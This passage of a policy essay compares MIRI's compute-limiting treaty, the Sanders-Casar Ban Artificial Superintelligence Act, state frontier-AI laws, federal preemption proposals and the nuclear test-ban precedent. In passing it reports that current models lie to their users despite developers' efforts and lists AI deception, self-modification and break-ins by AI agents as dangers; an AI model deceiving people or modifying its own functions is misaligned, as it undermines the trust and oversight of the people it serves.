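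These polls are reasonable evidence that many Americans would accept slower development, but they don't show support for any particular law. They also don't show the "strong public buy-in" that the statement requires before lifting the prohibition.

### A treaty that limits training

Scher and colleagues, four researchers at MIRI, drafted a treaty to show what the statement's prohibition might look like in practice, which partly answers the commenter who wanted details. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the most dangerous AI development worldwide until it could continue safely, which might take decades.

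The treaty doesn't depend on officials recognising a superintelligence when they see one. Instead it limits the computing power that anyone may use to train a model:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Smaller training runs need neither.

The upper limit on training computation is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Ten thousand H100 chips could reach it in about 28 hours at full speed. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computation. Governments could change the limits later.

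The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with only the permitted number of unmonitored chips couldn't quickly train a forbidden model. People could still use existing models. The treaty would restrict research on new algorithms, since models can improve without more computing power.

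The argument is meant to persuade moderates as well as pessimists. Scher and colleagues think AI developers are not on track to solve alignment, but write that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Governments require the nuclear industry to take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

A moderate can accept the comparison but draw a different conclusion, because nuclear regulators license power stations that meet their standards. Scher and colleagues answer that a regulator couldn't do this for superintelligence, since nobody knows how to align it. But someone who thinks good regulation would cut the 10% risk to 1% has much less reason to give up decades of AI progress.

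Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and America's lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They still think racing is worse. They add that a halt would help with other problems, such as mass unemployment and misuse of AI, so people who don't fear misalignment might support it.

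### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced his bill on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released its Astra model. In a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he argued that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control of the technology, society shouldn't let them make it more advanced. He introduced S. 5493 in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

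The Act would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Nobody could develop or deploy a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a repost of the sponsors' press release, says destroying or disempowering humanity includes overthrowing the federal government.

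The pause would cover any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House bill would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning these systems during the pause, and from deploying unreleased ones. Afterwards, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release.

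The penalties are far heavier than those in the state laws. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The Standard reports that others could be barred from working in the AI industry for ten years. A company could forfeit intellectual property and lose its authorisation to operate, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it.

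A bill that bans superintelligence has to define it, and the definitions in circulation differ more than their shared name suggests.

| Text | Better than whom | At what |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's signing page | All humans, significantly | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| FLI's launch announcement | All humans | Most cognitive tasks |
| MIRI's treaty | Humans, substantially | All cognitive tasks |
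| Act, summary of early September | Matches or exceeds "human" performance | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| Act, as introduced | Exceeds "human" performance | Most domains |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, gives an early definition of superintelligence. The definition would also have covered systems that someone could easily modify to meet it. Today's leading models arguably match people across a broad range of tasks, so the wording might have banned products already on sale. The sponsors narrowed it within three weeks, which supports Tegmark's view that legislators can work out definitions once they begin.

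The narrower version still doesn't specify which humans it means. If it means an average adult, a court might find that a current model qualifies, and OpenAI's president has said that Astra may be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If it means the best expert in each field, the ban might not apply for years. Sanders described superintelligence on X as "smarter than any human", which is a stricter definition than the one in his bill.

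The part about disempowering humanity avoids that comparison but would be very hard to test safely. The Act therefore also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Scher and colleagues note that current models already lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts. A strict reading of "deceive" would therefore cover most frontier models, and the scope of the ban would depend heavily on how the department interpreted it.

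The treaty and the Act try to prevent the same outcome in quite different ways:

| | MIRI's treaty | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Worldwide | The United States, which would seek agreements with other countries |
| Main method | Limits on training, chips and research | A ban on defined systems and dangerous characteristics |
| Training limit | 10^24 operations | 10^25 during the pause, then a charter |
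| Existing models | Stay in use | Probably stay available, with no retraining of covered ones during the pause |
| When it ends | When development can continue safely | The pause ends when the department is ready, the ban never does |
| Enforcement | Monitoring by the coalition and by each government | A federal department and the courts |
| Status in December 2026 | A researchers' proposal | In committee in both chambers |

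### Why 10^25 operations loses moderates

AI models had probably passed the Act's threshold by 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released that year. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which anyone could download in 2024. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed could reach the threshold in 12 days. So the pause would stop companies from training new models at the scale of GPT-4, as well as at the scale of the latest models.

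Moderates have accepted the same threshold for other purposes. The EU's systemic-risk rules and Anthropic's June 2026 framework both use it to help decide which developers must test and report on their models. A threshold can reasonably be low when crossing it means completing a risk assessment, because a mistake does little harm. A ban at the same threshold would stop a lot of work that moderates consider safe.

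The restriction on fine-tuning makes this worse. If a company discovered during the pause that criminals could trick its released model into helping with cyberattacks, it couldn't retrain the model to refuse unless the Act has an exception for repairs, though it could add outside filters or withdraw the product. A university that wanted to adapt the Llama model for medical research would apparently have to wait as well. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs, but many researchers build on large existing models.

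Nobody can predict how long the pause would last. Whether the department is "fully staffed" depends on Congress funding it, the Senate confirming a secretary, and the department finding experts whom AI companies also want to hire. An administration that opposed the law could delay these steps, prolonging the pause for reasons unrelated to safety, while one that wanted to end the pause could hire quickly and write weak rules.

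That second possibility should worry pessimists because the Act's pause would end when an office was ready, even if nobody had made progress on alignment. The statement's conditions, by contrast, concern scientific knowledge and public consent. The Act's permanent ban would remain, but once the pause ended, officials would have to spot a forbidden system from a company's plans or from early signs during training.

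Pessimists also have reason to think 10^25 is too high. Scher and colleagues call DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B near-frontier models for late 2025, and these took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train. A company could use nearly twice as much computing power as either one took without triggering the pause, and better algorithms would make the resulting model more capable. The secretary would adjust the threshold every year but could raise or lower it. A single threshold can't easily satisfy both those who want to keep using today's methods and those who think these methods are the problem.

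The ban's permanence divides the statement's signatories. Bengio wants researchers to find a safe way to advance towards superintelligence, but the Act would prohibit the last step even if they found one. One of Tegmark's commenters had argued that permanence doesn't matter because governments can always lift a ban. But Congress would have to pass a new law to do so, and the Act sets no test for when it should. Moderates who signed for a conditional prohibition could fairly say that the Act isn't what they supported.

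Casar acknowledges another common objection, that the United States shouldn't stop without an international agreement. MIRI's own figures support it to some extent. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that even a joint American and Chinese pause would gain only a couple of years unless other countries joined. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated nuclear limits with Mikhail Gorbachev, and the Act would direct the government to seek similar agreements. A unilateral pause might show China that Washington was serious, but it would also give away the main concession Washington could offer in return.

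Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told AP that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", which is a pessimist's reason for supporting it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". He doesn't claim that disaster is likely, so his argument works for anyone who thinks the stakes are too high to gamble with.

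Others who take the danger seriously have not backed a prohibition. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with confronting superintelligence but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had already called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

The bill was still in committee in both chambers in early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Trump would still be president, and his executive order on AI rules out compulsory licensing of new models.

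In the week of 30 November, a new group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress, which moves slowly, enough time to write good laws. This argument doesn't require believing that alignment is impossible, though a moderate might ask why Congress would hurry during a pause.

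## Whether modest measures lead to stronger ones or replace them

*Irreplaceable* calls for a halt first and careful laws afterwards. Most measures that both pessimists and moderates support would come in the opposite order, starting with published plans and incident reports. Supporters of that order expect the early measures to make stronger rules possible, while critics expect them to replace stronger rules.

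### Two predictions about the same law

A government that may someday need to block a training run needs officials who can understand a risk assessment, and California's confidential filings give some of them practice. Each report also adds to the evidence legislators can cite when they propose stronger measures. Companies that already give outsiders access may find further requirements easier to accept.

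Amodei makes a similar argument about competition in his November essay. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that once a few have done so, rivals become much more interested in that practice. Zvi answers that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set this example, and that doing so draws others into the race.

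AI company employees proposed a first step in an open letter published in July 2026. The 1,224 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi says he would have been more explicit about the threat to human survival, but he praises the wording because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

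Nate Soares thinks this kind of restraint backfires. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls advising the drafters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, to say openly that AI could cause extinction and to ask for strong regulation. They didn't, and politicians treated the bill as ordinary red tape. Ted Cruz said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would protect established companies from new ones. Soares thinks listeners found the request "fishy" because people who expect everyone to die would usually ask for more than annual reports.

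One of the bill's drafters, a friend of Soares, drew the opposite lesson and thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares admits that the veto fits both readings, and offers the reception of his book as better evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly and a sixth gave a qualified statement. But the members of Congress who praised it in private would not do so in public, and they would have to vote publicly to pass a law.

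Later events gave a little support to each of their views. California enacted the milder SB 53 in 2025, as the friend might have predicted. A year later, Sanders and Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, so a blunt demand can at least reach Congress.

Leahy and Gabe make a harsher version of Soares's argument on a forum for effective altruists. They say that people who privately want to stop AI development but publicly endorse something milder are lying, and that this makes those who openly call for a stop look like a fringe. Their main example is the "responsible scaling policy", a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more dangerous, which they think makes continued scaling look safe.

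One commenter replied that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide the higher figure. Another suspected that many people who don't call for a stop don't want one. Both replies are fair, but neither refutes Soares, who objects to hiding the higher figure, not to accepting $15.

### How much harm a modest measure would have to do

The invented example shows when a pessimist should refuse a modest measure. The pessimist there put the chance of catastrophe at 80%, so an immediate halt was worth 70 units and the warning measure 21. If this person thinks there is a 50% chance of a halt if the measure fails, their expected gain without it is 0.5 × 70 = 35, which is more than 21.

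With the measure, the pessimist gains about 70 if a halt still comes and 21 if it doesn't. If passing the measure cuts the chance of a halt from 50% to 29%, the expected gain is 0.29 × 70 + 0.71 × 21, or about 35, the same as without the measure. So the pessimist should support the measure unless it lowers the chance of a halt by more than about 21 percentage points.

The largest acceptable reduction in the chance of a halt depends on how likely a halt was without the measure. Someone who put that chance at 90% should refuse a measure that would lower it by more than about four percentage points.

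The moderate counts a halt as a loss of 5 units, so cutting its chance by 21 percentage points is worth about 1 unit, more than the 0.4 units the measure is worth in itself. A moderate and a pessimist can therefore vote for the same law while hoping it has opposite effects on the chance of a halt.

Neither Soares nor his critics have measured whether modest policies lead to stronger ones or replace them. But researchers can study this, unlike the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, because it concerns how legislators, voters and companies behave after a modest policy passes.

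### State laws since 2024

Each state law was stricter than the one before it. New York's law set a shorter reporting deadline than California's and a higher fine for repeat violations, and Illinois then added annual outside audits.

The pattern is less clear if we start from SB 1047, because California's legislators followed its 2024 veto with a milder bill, SB 53. New York's governor then bargained towards SB 53's level, which helped to weaken the bill her legislature had passed. SB 53 also gave Illinois a text to build on. More capable models were alarming legislators throughout this period, so the sequence can't show how much each law influenced the next. None of the three states' laws lets the state block a model.

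Two members of the next Congress illustrate both routes. Scott Wiener, who won a House seat in November, has moved toward stronger measures in steps. He wrote SB 53, and according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), he wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines, which goes well beyond his state law. Ro Khanna went directly to stronger measures. He opposed SB 1047 but has co-sponsored the superintelligence ban, and he reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist.

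### What federal preemption would buy

Preemption is the most direct way for a modest law to replace a stronger one, because a federal law could cancel stricter state rules and forbid new ones. The White House has sought it since at least December 2025, when an executive order directed officials to draft recommendations for overriding conflicting state AI laws, according to the National Governors Association briefing *In Summary*. Proposals differ widely in what they offer in return for preemption.

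| Proposal | What federal law would add | What states would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 attempt in Congress | Nothing | Power to regulate AI |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Action on child safety, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and education | Conflicting AI laws |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Rules based on recent and pending state laws | Separate state rules for frontier models |
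| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Safety plans, audits twice a year, incident reports, fines of up to $1 million a day | Laws on how developers build models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as its co-author was rewriting it in November 2026 | Wider incident reporting, plus disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement | Only laws weaker than the federal one |

The 269-page June draft came from House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Its audits and fines were tougher than those in any state law, but safety advocates, labour groups and civil society organisations criticised its preemption clause. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state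 laws* (2026).

The draft would have left alone state rules on how people use AI, along with general privacy, consumer and civil rights laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The package was later split into 11 bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, contains the rules for frontier developers and would let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

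If Congress adopted California's 15-day reporting deadline as a ceiling on state rules, the federal law would override New York's 72-hour deadline. If Congress adopted it as a floor, New York could keep its deadline and another state could still choose 48 hours. Even a temporary ceiling, lasting three years from 2027, could stop states from responding during most of the period that Amodei considers critical.

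Amodei wants any federal bill to mainly set minimum standards. Zvi agrees, and would accept only the narrowest preemption of rules on frontier models, though he would allow more on issues such as deepfakes and content labels. Trahan's rewrite moves towards their position. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte hadn't signed on to it and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

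### The White House accord

Few bills were moving before the accord of 29 September 2026, so its voluntary promises had little legislation to displace. On 16 September, Senator Rand Paul had blocked a bill by his fellow Republican John Kennedy to require a kill switch in advanced AI systems. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy refused because another study could delay action (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Critics of modest measures likewise argue that they delay stronger ones, though Kennedy's own bill was fairly modest.

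Hours before the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations between Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill the same day (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner, like Kennedy, had asked for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, so neither failure shows what a majority of senators wanted.

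In the one-page accord, the companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories also agreed to develop industry standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

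Federal AI policy became milder in 2026 after its strongest intervention. In June, Trump asked developers to voluntarily submit new models for government review before release. That month the administration also used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, then lifted the controls. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that by September the White House had apparently moved towards self-policing.

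The accord didn't end the push for legislation, since Trahan was strengthening her bill in November. There is also little sign that the accord prompted any legislation. Amodei mentions in his essay that it supports outside evaluators, but he had proposed them two weeks before the signing. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. That report will be a better test of whether the administration wants to build on the accord.

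### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise in its responsible scaling policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

This supports the warning that Leahy and Gabe gave about such policies. A pledge that applies only to a company with a comfortable lead stops applying in a close race, when people have the most reason to want a pause. For more than two years, the original promise had also helped Anthropic argue that it could scale responsibly.

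But Anthropic's pledges were an imperfect guide to its conduct. Nine months after weakening the promise, it delayed the main training of its next model anyway. Amodei's newer promise to stop if safe development proves impossible depends on what the company believes, which outsiders can't check.

SB 53 made part of the old approach law. It requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, much as Anthropic had done voluntarily, but it doesn't require the plan to include a pause. Legislators adopted the part that companies could accept, so a voluntary pledge can lead to a binding rule that leaves out the pledge's most demanding promise.

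### The test ban of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is a useful comparison because its consequences are known. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had discussed banning all tests, but the Americans and Soviets couldn't agree on how many inspections each would allow to check for secret underground explosions, so the treaty left underground tests legal.

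President Kennedy won his military chiefs' support for the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty partly by promising a vigorous programme of underground testing. Both superpowers conducted about two-thirds of their nuclear tests after signing it. The treaty greatly reduced the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public. The American protest movement then shrank, and the Vietnam War drew many activists away. Large protests against nuclear weapons didn't return until the early 1980s.

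After the partial ban, governments agreed in 1968 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap the size of underground tests, though that cap took effect only in 1990. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996, 33 years after the partial ban. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

A supporter of small steps can point out that a complete ban wasn't available in 1963, so the partial one may have given nothing up. The invented pessimist should accept a warning measure on the same condition, that no stronger measure is given up for it. A critic can answer that the treaty took away the public pressure that might have produced a complete ban sooner. Both could be right, but a delay like the 33 years between the two treaties matters more for AI, since a pessimist doesn't expect to have that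 long. If better safeguards ended the break-ins by AI agents without making more capable models controllable, voters might likewise lose interest in stronger measures.

The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s tried to keep modest measures from replacing stronger ones by asking for everything at once. Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst, called for both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. She thought the public avoided campaigns against single weapons because they involved technical arguments. According to *Freeze AI!* in The Nation, which recommends the movement as a model, about a million people marched for the freeze in New York, and voters approved it in ballots that covered roughly a third of the electorate. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity", as Rothman (2026) recalls in *Why AI Doomers Look to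 the Nuclear Freeze Movement*. The superpowers never adopted it, although they agreed in 1987 to abolish a whole class of missiles.

### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and from January they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many were angry about data centres, so the poll doesn't show how many wanted rules for frontier models.

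The proposed bills include several modest measures and a few drastic ones. Besides the FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill, Warner wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead the testing of AI models, and Senator Maria Cantwell proposes mandatory reports on loss of control and unsafe recursive self-improvement. Sanders, Casar and Khanna want prohibitions, as does Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, whose framework would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

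Democrats haven't settled who would write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI, but some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a similar panel there to protect their own jurisdiction. House members of both parties have launched an AI safety caucus. Cruz, who blocked Warner's bill, hopes for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" next year, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

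Trump can veto any of these bills. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A safety law will therefore probably need Republican support or the president's signature. For a year, the White House has wanted federal law to preempt state law, so the choice in 2027 may be between a federal law that limits the states and no federal law. If so, whether the bill stops anyone from going further should matter more to a pessimist than how strict it is at first.

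Irreplaceable rejects that kind of bargain. Its slogan is "Freeze AI Now", and it demands that ordinary people have a say in how companies use AI and a stake in the economy it creates. It also demands a slowdown to prevent systems that threaten human existence. Partners in its October walkout included National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and Public Citizen. Irreplaceable's education fund and three other groups have asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing and releasing new models, as Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports. One of those groups, the Alliance for Secure AI, had called for something more measured than the Sanders bill weeks after the bill appeared.

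Even Irreplaceable's campaign would proceed in stages. *Our Plan* sets out a year of building support, a year of forming a coalition, and pressure on candidates in the 2028 election. Campaigners would then push a new president and Congress to act in 2029, so that binding rules are in place by 1 January 2030. Kokotajlo estimated in July that there is an even chance AI research will be fully automated a year before that date.
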